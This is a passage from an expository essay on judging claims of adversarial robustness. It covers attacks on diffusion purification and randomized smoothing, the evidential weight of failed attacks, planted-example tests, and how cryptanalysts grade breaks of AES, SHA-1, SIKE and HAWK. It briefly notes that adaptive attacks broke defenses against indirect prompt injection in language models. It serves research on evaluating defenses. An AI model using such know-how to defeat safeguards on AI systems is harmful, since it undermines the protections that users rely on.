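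AutoAttack did even worse than the standard EOT attack, leaving accuracy at 85.46%. It normally stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, which is sensible if the model is deterministic. But a randomized defense may misclassify an image by chance, and may well classify it correctly on the next run.

### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, a defense from 2022, adds noise to an input image, which is supposed to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%.

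Calculating an exact gradient requires going back through every cleaning step, and storing all the steps can take more memory than a computer has. DiffPure's designers used a numerical method to reconstruct the gradient without storing the steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated gradients through a shorter cleaning process with fewer steps. With a limit of 8/255, they measured DiffPure's accuracy at 74.38% using the designers' method and 46.84% using their own. The accuracy of GDMP, another defense of this type, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

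GDMP's designers tested it with BPDA. The simplest form of BPDA assumes that cleaning a picture hardly changes it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is roughly true of blurring and compression, but that diffusion models considerably change even unattacked pictures. With a diffusion model, BPDA therefore calculates its directions for a defense that behaves quite differently from the real one.

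Later tests of DiffPure report different results partly because they count success differently. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient and reported 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's figure. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that testing each picture once underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit it. Kassis and colleagues cleaned each picture ten times and reported both the majority vote and whether any run was wrong.

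| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Criterion | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Single run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Single run, averaged over five repetitions | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Standard robust accuracy | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | No error in ten runs | 17.19% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the tests used different attacks, different samples of pictures and, in some cases, different classifiers. The last two rows share a classifier and an attack, and changing only the criterion more than halves the accuracy. The accuracy originally claimed is too high under any of these criteria. DiffPure keeps more than a third of its pictures safe if the attacker cannot retry, but it is nearly useless if the attacker can.

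The 17.19% also comes from a harsher test than "ten tries" suggests. Kassis and colleagues describe an attack with up to 100 steps that checks ten runs at each step and stops at the first error, so a picture could have up to 1,000 chances to cause an error. A picture with a steady error rate of 1% would almost certainly cause one in 1,000 runs. If the attacker then submitted it to the real defense ten times, with new noise each time, the chance of at least one error would be less than 10%. The figure makes sense for an attacker who can retry without limit. To measure the risk from an attacker who gets only ten tries, the critic should save the finished pictures and test them again with fresh noise.

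The choice of criterion matters much less for MimicDiffusion, a newer defense with a claimed accuracy of 92.67%. Its original evaluation lacked a useful gradient because the input affects the output only through a path that standard software ignores by default. Kassis and colleagues included that path and measured an accuracy of 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single error counted as a break.

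They also made smooth changes that spread across neighboring pixels, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting to about 3%. This attack keeps the altered picture similar to the original by a measure of human perception, but it isn't restricted to the 8/255 limit. It is a reason to doubt that DiffPure would stop a real attacker, but it doesn't refute the claim about changes within that limit.

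Critics can get these gradients wrong too. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code mistakenly calculated gradients for one set of cleaning steps and applied them to another. When they ran the same attack with their own gradient code, DiffPure's accuracy under the any-error criterion fell from 22.66% to 10.16%.

Evaluations of this kind still require a lot of computation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) lists memory limits and unstable results caused by randomness as continuing obstacles. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies diffusion purification to audio and tests its defense with BPDA and EOT because full gradients take too much computation. BPDA performed badly as an attack on images purified by diffusion models, so a good result against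 it should be treated as weak evidence that the audio defense is robust.

### Randomized smoothing

Some randomized defenses come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g, which gives the label that f would most often give to noisy copies of the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

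Here η is random noise and σ is its standard deviation for each pixel. Suppose f gives the most common label with a probability of at least p_A and any other label with a probability of at most p_B. No change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right)$$

can then alter g's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. If σ is 0.5 and f calls 99% of the noisy copies a 7, the certified radius R is about 1.16.

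The proof works because a small change to a picture shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case for two labels, all of f's mistakes lie in the direction of the shift. The share of copies with the correct label then falls to

$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right),$$

which stays above one half as long as the change is smaller than R.

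Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies, and choose a lower bound that allows at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which g is not robust. Among 10,000 certificates, one would therefore expect at most ten to be wrong. The 0.1% is the chance that the random copies were unrepresentative when the researchers issued the certificate, not the success rate of an attack. No attack within the radius of a correct certificate can change g's answer, however often the attacker tries, but if the certificate is wrong, one attack might work every time.

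When a critic reports a successful attack inside the certified radius, a bug or a misunderstanding is much more likely than the certificate failing by chance. The critic may have measured the perturbation in the wrong norm. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, which is well outside a certified radius of 0.5. The code that computes the certificate may also contain an error.

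The critic may instead have attacked single noisy runs. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a change half that size could raise the per-run error rate to 12%, and an attacker with five tries would then succeed up to 48% of the time. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only the most common answer over all possible noise. In practice, the defense estimates that answer from a limited number of noisy copies and gives no answer if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make this happen often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

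An attack that succeeds outside the certified radius does not contradict the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet pictures and succeeded on 17% of them at 1.5 times the radius and on 53% at twice the radius. The guarantee is modest, since their classifier had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 67% on unaltered pictures.

### Reporting a partial break

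Many attacks on randomized defenses lower accuracy without bringing it to zero. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know the accuracy before and after the attack, measured by the same criterion, and the accuracy of an undefended model under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues' results for their own defense show why the undefended model matters. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

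| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, no attack | 89.04 ± 0.34% | 81.12 ± 0.54% |
| Defense, standard EOT attack | 70.79 ± 0.53% | 33.83 ± 0.44% |
| Defense, improved attack | 6.34 ± 0.35% | 29.91 ± 0.35% |
| Undefended model under attack | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, under attack | 37.10% | 45.30% |

On Imagenette, the defense is barely better than no defense. On CIFAR-10, it provides real protection, most of which remains under the improved attack, but adversarial training without randomness does better. It would be fair to call the defense "broken" on Imagenette but misleading to call it that on CIFAR-10.

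The report should also give the number of runs and an interval, and explain what the interval covers. Sitawarin and colleagues tested each finished set of pictures ten times, and their ± figures are 95% intervals that cover the defense's randomness but not the choice of pictures. Lee and Kim's 46.84% has a standard deviation of 1.44 points over five repetitions on the same 512 pictures, but the usual margin of error for a sample of 512 is about 4.3 points. More repetitions would reduce the uncertainty from random variation between runs, but not from the choice of pictures. A critic can include both by averaging the runs for each picture and then calculating the margin of error across pictures.

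Small samples are common because the attacks are slow. *Keep It Real* describes an attack on a weaker version of a diffusion defense that started from 64 correctly classified pictures and took two days on two graphics processors. The estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or 9 of the 64 pictures, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 25%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the defense fails on most pictures, but not to rank it against a defense with 20% accuracy.

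## Judging an attack that found nothing

An attack that finds nothing is usually harder to judge than a failed replication, although a successful attack is usually easier. A failed attack is as ambiguous as a null result in psychology, and the critic can only guess at its power, which is how likely it was to find a weakness if one existed.

### The arithmetic of a failed attack

Call a defense weak if it is less robust than its designers claim, and let d be the probability that a certain attack would break it if it is weak. Suppose, as before, that critics of a defense that is as robust as claimed report a false break 1% of the time. They then report no break the other 99% of the time, and the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is

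$$\frac{P(\text{no break} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{no break} \mid \text{claim false})} = \frac{0.99}{1-d}.$$

| Chance of breaking a weak defense (d) | Likelihood ratio for the claim | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66% | 18% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 83% | 35% |
| 95% | 19.8 | 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 92% |

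When an attack that would find a real weakness half the time fails, a reader's confidence in the claim rises from 50% to only 66%. Had it succeeded, the ratio against the claim would have been 50, and confidence would have dropped to 2%. The rate of false breaks hardly affects how much a failed attack supports the claim, although it matters a lot when judging a break. Raising that rate from 1% to 5% lowers the ratio in the second row only from 1.98 to 1.9.

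A reader who initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true needs a likelihood ratio of at least 171 to reach 95%, so the attack may miss at most 0.6% of weak defenses. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) argues more generally that a test justifies accepting a claim only if it discriminates well enough for the claim's prior probability.

### Defenses that survived their designers' attacks

Starting from 10% fits the record of published defenses between 2018 and 2020. Of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, seven relied on gradients that an ordinary attack could not use. Under each paper's own threat model, their attacks got past six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training. For one of them, the reported accuracy was only 16% with changes of up to 0.015 per pixel, because its designers had already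 tested it with a strong attack.

Some of the failed attacks in those papers were very weak. One paper proposed detecting adversarial examples by measuring how far an input lies from its neighbors. Its designers attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it worked, and failed. Athalye and colleagues got past it with adversarial examples that they had made without taking the detector into account at all, just by choosing ones that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. (The designers told them that they had not intended the method as a defense.)

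Designers then began to test their defenses more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no designers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and broke every one, though almost all had survived an adaptive attack by their own designers. They told the designers of all thirteen, and everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

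Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Many evaluations also used an attack designed to maximize the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have produced an error.

The two studies examined 22 defenses and broke 20, so 9% survived. That figure is only a rough guide to the starting probability that a new defense works. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, and took only one where they expected several to fail in the same way, although they did not drop any after seeing the results. They also counted any substantial drop below the claimed accuracy as a break, and they do not say that the techniques have no merit. Both survivors used adversarial training, so a new defense of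 that type should start with a higher probability than one that depends on an unfamiliar trick.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in text that Google's Gemini models read, notes that many academic evaluations of defenses against such instructions still use attacks that are not adapted to the defense. Attackers have since broken twelve language-model defenses by adapting their attacks to them.

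### When the attacker stops

The reported accuracy also depends on how long the attacker keeps working on the attack. Zhang and colleagues published the intermediate results of their corrected attack on "ensemble everything everywhere", the defense that combines noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. Each row below adds a refinement to the attack in the previous row, except for AutoAttack, which is a separate attack.

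| Attack on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| 500 small steps along the gradient | 54.0% |
| Designing the changes on a simplified copy of the defense | 32.6% |
| Averaging over the defense's random choices | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

An attacker who stopped at the second or third row could have truthfully reported that the defense withstood the attack on more than half of the pictures. The simplified copy made the largest difference. It replaced the defense's unusual rule for combining its layers' answers with a plain average, which gave much more useful gradients, and many of the pictures made using the copy also fooled the real defense.

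### Fifteen failed attacks of one kind

Running more attacks helps less than it seems to if they share a weakness. Malware detectors often describe a program by a list of yes-or-no features, and an attacker tries to evade detection by flipping some of them. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) re-examined PAD-SMA, which researchers considered the most robust defense of this kind. It had stayed more than 83% accurate against 15 gradient-based attacks, even with no limit on the number of changes. A new attack designed for yes-or-no features succeeded 94.56% of the time without a limit and 36.34% when it changed fewer than ten features.

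If each of the 15 attacks had had an independent 50% chance of breaking a weak defense, all 15 would have failed against one only once in 32,768 cases. A reader who started at 10% should then have been more than 99.9% sure of the defense. But existing gradient attacks work poorly on yes-or-no features, so they were likely to fail together. If a weak defense has probability s of defeating every attack of a certain kind, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s, however many such attacks fail. A shared design flaw limits the evidence from repeated replications in the same way. If s is 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10, and a reader who starts at 10% never gets past 53%. A single attack that works on a different principle can therefore provide more evidence than another dozen of the same kind.

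### Planting an adversarial example

Psychologists can check a method on an effect that nobody disputes. Attackers can do something similar by building a network that certainly has an adversarial example and seeing whether their attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call their version the binarization test, because the network they build has only two possible answers. In its basic form, it works as follows:

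1. Take a test picture x and remove the last layer of the defended network. The remaining layers, written f*, turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, from which the last layer used to choose a label.
2. Make 999 random altered copies of x within the allowed limit, and one more copy, x_b, in which every pixel changes by the full limit.
3. Train a new last layer g that answers 0 for x and the 999 copies, and 1 for x_b. If it cannot get all of them right, skip this picture.
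4. Run the designers' original attack on the new network, starting from x, and record whether it finds any allowed change that turns the answer into 1.

The new network h satisfies

$$h(x) = g(f^*(x)) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \|x_b - x\|_\infty = \epsilon,$$

so x_b is an adversarial example within the limit. An attack that reports that there is none is wrong. Because the new network keeps every layer but the last, anything in those layers that blocked the attack before will probably still block it. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95% for a pass.

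The planted example must also be hard to find by luck, so they check this by letting a random search make about as many guesses as the attack. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often, a good score for the attack means little. The tester can also make the planted example so hard to find that even a good attack misses it. They recommend starting with a very hard version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack never reaches that point, it fails the test.

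Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had broken, and eleven evaluations failed. Two of the eleven were for defenses that nobody had yet broken, so the test could give a warning in advance. For one of these defenses, the designers' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and its code had a bug that let the model change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 100% on the test, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense included a detector for adversarial examples, but its designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both at once reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

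The two evaluations that passed were also faulty. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the model's own answer instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake the model had already made. The test cannot catch this bug, because the new network always gives the correct answer for the original picture. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

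The test caught eleven of thirteen faulty evaluations, which is a good result. But every original evaluation in the sample overestimated robustness, so the study cannot show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust defense. The score also does not estimate d, because a planted example may be easier or harder to find than a real one. A low score is more informative than a high one. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere", the evaluation scored only 60%, which was good reason to distrust its results even before their own attack succeeded.

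Four of the improved attacks in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues also failed the test, even though they had broken their targets. Those breaks still count, because even a poor attack can break a defense, but when an attack finds nothing, the result is informative only if the attack is good.

### Does a bad evaluation count against the defense?

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that critics should not have to produce adversarial examples to reject a defense. They compare a defense paper to a purported proof that P ≠ NP, which would show that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. A critic can reject such a proof by saying that "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9", without having to prove that P = NP. A defense paper also makes a claim of impossibility, that no attack can succeed, so they think readers should presume that a defense is not robust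 until its evaluation shows otherwise.

Under this rule, Carlini could have stopped after showing that Sabre's evaluation misapplied BPDA, without breaking each new version. The designers would then have had to supply a sound evaluation before anyone took the defense seriously again. This seems fair, because the designers know their system best and are asking others to rely on it.

A defense may be robust even if its designers tested it badly. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this, and say only that an evaluation that fails their test should give no confidence that the defense works. Their results do not support a stronger claim, because the two defenses whose evaluations passed turned out to be weak, as did all eleven whose evaluations failed.

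In the arithmetic above, a worthless attack has a d of zero and a likelihood ratio of about 1. Suppose a reader gave a defense a 10% chance of being robust, raised that to 69% after an apparently excellent attack failed, and then learned that a bug had kept the attack from working. The reader should return to 10%, because the bug removes the evidence for robustness without adding evidence against it. The reader again thinks the defense is probably weak because of what happened to earlier defenses.

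Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, makes the same distinction for a different kind of claim. Her procedure tests whether an algorithm predicts what it should, such as success at university, better than something it should not, such as an applicant's race. An algorithm must pass to be called valid in this respect, but she describes a failure to pass as inconclusive. A company could reasonably reject an algorithm or a defense because of an inconclusive result, but that result does not show that the algorithm predicts race better or that anyone has broken the defense.

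### What makes a failed attack informative

The philosopher Mayo (2025) writes in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim H only to the extent that H has passed a test that "probably would have found evidence that H is false" if H were false. She calls such a test severe. A defense that survives an attack has therefore passed a severe test only if the attack would very probably have broken a weak defense.

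Mayo gives an example in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018). She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. She also weighs three copies of her own one-pound book, and every scale correctly registers the extra three pounds. It would be a strange coincidence if scales that weighed the books correctly all went wrong only when she stepped on them. Planting a known adversarial example tests an attack in the same way that the books test the scales. Passing the test is less reassuring for an attack, because a pound of book weighs the same as a pound of anything else, but real adversarial examples may be hard to find in ways that planted ones are not.

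Mayo also distinguishes being badly tested from being false. Playfair, a nineteenth-century scientist, found a formula connecting the atomic weights and specific gravities of elements, but in half of the cases he had adjusted it to fit the data. The philosopher C. S. Peirce then paired the numbers arbitrarily and found about as many agreements. Mayo comments that the formula might still have been true, but that Playfair's method had done "a lousy job of testing it". Similarly, a defense might still work even if its designers' attack misses planted examples, but that attack has tested it badly.

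Mayo would reject some of the arithmetic in this section, because she does not assign a probability to a claim such as "this defense is robust". She uses severity, which measures how well a test has probed the claim, so she would drop the columns that start from 10% and 50%, but d would still matter. She also objects to judging evidence by likelihood ratios alone, as supporters of Bayes factors do when they compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, because that comparison can ignore how the researchers arrived at the data.

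Her objection applies to a common way of developing defenses. Suppose designers run AutoAttack, adjust their defense whenever the attack succeeds, and stop when it fails. The last run looks the same as a single attack on a finished defense, but the procedure was almost bound to end in a failed attack, whether or not the defense became robust. A reader who prefers likelihood ratios can account for this by asking how probable the whole sequence was, rather than only the last run. Athalye and colleagues recommend a final adaptive attack on the finished version, which they compare to evaluating a model on unseen test data.

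A test's severity also depends on the claim being tested. Running AutoAttack correctly is a severe test of the claim that a model keeps 62% accuracy against AutoAttack, and "ensemble everything everywhere" passed it. The same run was a poor test of the claim that no change within 8/255 lowers the accuracy below 62%, because AutoAttack had little chance of finding the changes that Zhang and colleagues later found.

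## What cryptanalysis teaches about grading breaks

Cryptographers can't be sure what a failed attack shows either, since nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no undiscovered weakness. But they have had much longer than machine learning researchers to agree on what counts as a successful attack. Under their conventions, an attack can refute a published claim about a cipher without giving anyone a reason to stop using the cipher.

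### The method is public and the key is secret

In the nineteenth century, armies needed to encrypt telegrams with a system that thousands of people could use. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a system. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that an army should lose nothing if the enemy captures the system. He also required a key that the users could change at will. An army that loses its key can choose a new one the same day, but replacing the whole system could take years.

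The principle also helps critics. Because the method is public, they all attack the same cipher and don't have to email the designers for missing code, as Carlini did with Sabre.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a referee. A standard game for encryption goes as follows:

1. The referee picks a random key and flips a coin to get a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
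2. The attacker, who knows the method but not the key, may ask the referee to encrypt any messages they like.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee encrypts m_b and hands over the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses the bit. Call the guess b′.

The attacker's advantage measures how much better they do than chance:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \left| 2\,P(b' = b) - 1 \right|$$

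An attacker's advantage is 0 for blind guessing, 0.5 for being right 75% of the time, and 1 for always being right. A complete security claim specifies values for t, q and γ, and is true if every attacker who performs at most t operations and makes at most q requests has an advantage of at most γ. One attack program that exceeds γ within those limits refutes the claim.

Some schemes can be broken with a single request. If a cipher always encrypts the same message to the same output, the attacker can ask for the encryption of m₀ in step 2 and compare it with what the referee returns in step 3. This attack wins every time, so practical encryption adds something new to each message. A small advantage is harder to demonstrate. A program that guesses correctly 50.1% of the time has to play about a million games before its record can be distinguished from luck.

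The limit on operations is essential because an attacker with unlimited time can try every key, which is called exhaustive search or brute force. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys in its smallest version. To count as a break, an attack on that version has to take fewer operations than trying them all.

### Four grades

Beating that number may mean very little in practice. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, therefore proposes four grades:

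| Grade | What the attack achieves | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzed | Exploits some structure in the cipher but is no cheaper than exhaustive search | 2¹⁰⁰ operations and 2⁸⁰ memory, for a 128-bit key | None |
| Attacked | Beats exhaustive search but remains practically impossible | 2²²⁰ operations, for a 256-bit key | None |
| Wounded | Beats exhaustive search and might become practical with improvements | 2¹⁰⁰ operations | Perhaps change the algorithm |
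| Broken | Is feasible now or in the near future | 2⁸⁰ operations | Change the algorithm |

A fair comparison between an attack and exhaustive search has to include memory as well as time. The example in the first row takes 2¹⁰⁰ time, less than the 2¹²⁸ of exhaustive search, but anyone who could afford the memory it needs could instead buy 2²⁸ processors and divide the keys among them. Each processor would have 2¹⁰⁰ keys to try, so exhaustive search would finish just as soon with far less equipment.

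Aumasson's use of "broken" is narrower than the usual one. When The Register (2011) called AES broken in a headline, so many readers protested that it added a note explaining that cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack on it is faster than brute force.

### AES, slightly faster and slightly weaker

*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the attack behind that headline. It was the first attack to recover a key from the full cipher faster than exhaustive search. For 128-bit keys it takes 2^126.1 operations, which makes it about 3.7 times faster. A computer with ten billion processors, each testing ten billion keys a second, would need about 108 billion years for exhaustive search and 29 billion for the biclique attack.

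Even the factor of 3.7 is a theoretical estimate. Aumasson warns that such estimates tend to ignore constant factors and the time memory lookups take. *Better than Brute-Force* (Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues, 2012) defended a version of the attack by comparing hardware designs for it and for brute-force search. The disagreement did not matter to users, since AES remained the US government's standard and The Register commented that there was no better cipher to use.

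Cryptanalysts also attack deliberately weakened versions of ciphers. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Known techniques can break seven, and the remaining three are its security margin. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a seven-round attack, found by an AI model, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and no software needs to change because of it.

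The lack of progress is more informative than the attack itself. Attacks much faster than exhaustive search already reached seven rounds, and no further, in 2011, when Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger called improving on that limit one of the hardest challenges in the field. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more than the attack it found. Aumasson had already argued in *Too Much Crypto* that AES-128 would be safe with nine rounds.

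### SHA-1, from theory to practice

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, and people used it to sign documents and website certificates. Signing the fingerprint is only safe if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Trial and error finds one after about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed fewer than 2⁶⁹. That was about 2,000 times less work, but still too much for them to produce a collision.

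NIST, the US standards agency, treated this as a serious warning. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010, and the next year it opened a competition for a new hash function. Many other users were slower, and the main web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only around the start of 2017. That February, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The search took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor plus 110 years on one graphics card. NIST has since told agencies to phase out SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030.

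According to Aumasson, the 2017 SHA-1 collision used a refined version of the 2005 method and took about as much computation as researchers had estimated in 2005. Users therefore had 12 years' notice from the theoretical attack. The biclique attack on AES was also theoretical, but no plausible fall in the price of computing would make it practical.

### SIKE, broken in an hour

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its search for new standards. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022) posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which described an attack on the older scheme on which SIKE was based, along with code that recovered SIKE keys.

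According to slides by Castryck and Decru (2023), the best earlier general attack on an ordinary computer took a number of steps that grew as the fourth root of a large prime number p. For SIKE's smallest proposed version, p has 434 bits, so that attack would have taken about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. The final version of their own attack took about ten minutes on one processor core, or roughly 2⁴¹ clock cycles. Larger keys did not help much. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that the attack broke the largest version in about 20 hours.

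Anyone with the right software could check the result. *A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath* (Oudompheng and Pope, 2022) describes rewriting the attack in another mathematics program. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure and told people not to use it, and NIST did not standardize it.

The underlying scheme dated from 2011, so it had survived 11 years of public scrutiny.

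### Why designers withdrew a scheme over an impractical attack

NIST had advanced HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and eight other candidates to the third round of another competition (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature*). In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published an attack that effectively halved the length of HAWK's keys. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for cryptanalysts, the number of operations needed to find the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. For HAWK-512, meant for real use, Aumasson puts the new security level at no more than 108 bits, down from a target of 128. He calls the attack impractical at that size but "a meaningful break".

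HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. They could have restored its security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and NIST had other candidates. An impractical attack was enough to end HAWK because nobody depended on it yet.

Four months later, another impractical attack led to the opposite advice. Anthropic described a quantum algorithm that, for extremely large keys, beats known methods on problems underlying two encryption and signature standards that NIST had already adopted. Running it would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that cryptographers who reviewed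 the result recommended that users keep moving to the new standards, reasoning that a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. Anthropic did say that the result lowered its long-term confidence in the family of problems behind the two standards.

Impractical attacks are also harder to verify. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK code and check whether it recovers keys, whereas the seven-round AES attack exists only as an analysis. The AI model found that attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. When nobody can run an attack, critics have to persuade experts by argument, much as they do with a failed replication. Designers can make verification easier by publishing small challenge versions, such as HAWK-256, on which critics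 can demonstrate a method that would take too much computation at full size.

### The dispute over security proofs

Many schemes come with a security proof, but it is usually conditional. The proof shows how to convert any attacker who wins the game into a program that solves a certain mathematical problem, so if the problem is hard, so is winning. Suppose that solving the problem takes at least T operations and that the conversion multiplies the attacker's work by at most L. Then

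$$\text{cost of winning the game} \;\ge\; \frac{T}{L}.$$

If T is 2¹²⁸ and L is 2⁶⁰, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁶⁸ operations. The scheme may be much stronger, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

In their 2004 paper *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that cryptographers were overselling such results. The hard problem may turn out to be easy, L may be so large that the guarantee is useless at real key sizes, and the game may leave out something real attackers can do. Proofs can also contain mistakes that nobody notices for years. In 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Other researchers soon proved the result for RSA in a different way, but with a larger L.

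Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their criticism rested on philosophical errors and misconceptions about theoretical work. There is a good case for the proofs, because designers must say exactly what they claim when they state the game, and a correct proof shows that any sufficiently efficient attack within the game would also solve the hard problem. The gap in the OAEP proof did not lead to a break of RSA with OAEP, and researchers could repair the proof because the claim was exact.

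Later cases support Koblitz and Menezes on how to read a proof. SIKE had the usual conditional security proof, but Castryck and Decru solved the problem that the proof assumed was hard. HAWK's designers claimed additional security properties based on a published analysis. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim for the scheme as specified. Some of the games that define these properties let attackers register public keys of their own choosing, and HAWK's software hardly checked whether a key was valid. Proofs still have value, but a reader has to check the assumption, the size of L and the rules of the game before relying on one.

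Certificates for image classifiers avoid the first two problems, because they don't assume that any computational problem is hard and they involve no L. They share the third, because a certificate for pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover an attacker who crops the picture.

### What carries over to machine learning

A robustness claim can also be written as a game. The referee draws a test picture x with the correct label y and gives the attacker the picture and the model. The attacker wins by returning an allowed change that makes the model wrong. If the attacker may do unlimited work, the best possible chance of winning is

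$$\max_A \, P(A \text{ wins}) = 1 - R(\epsilon),$$

where R is robust accuracy.

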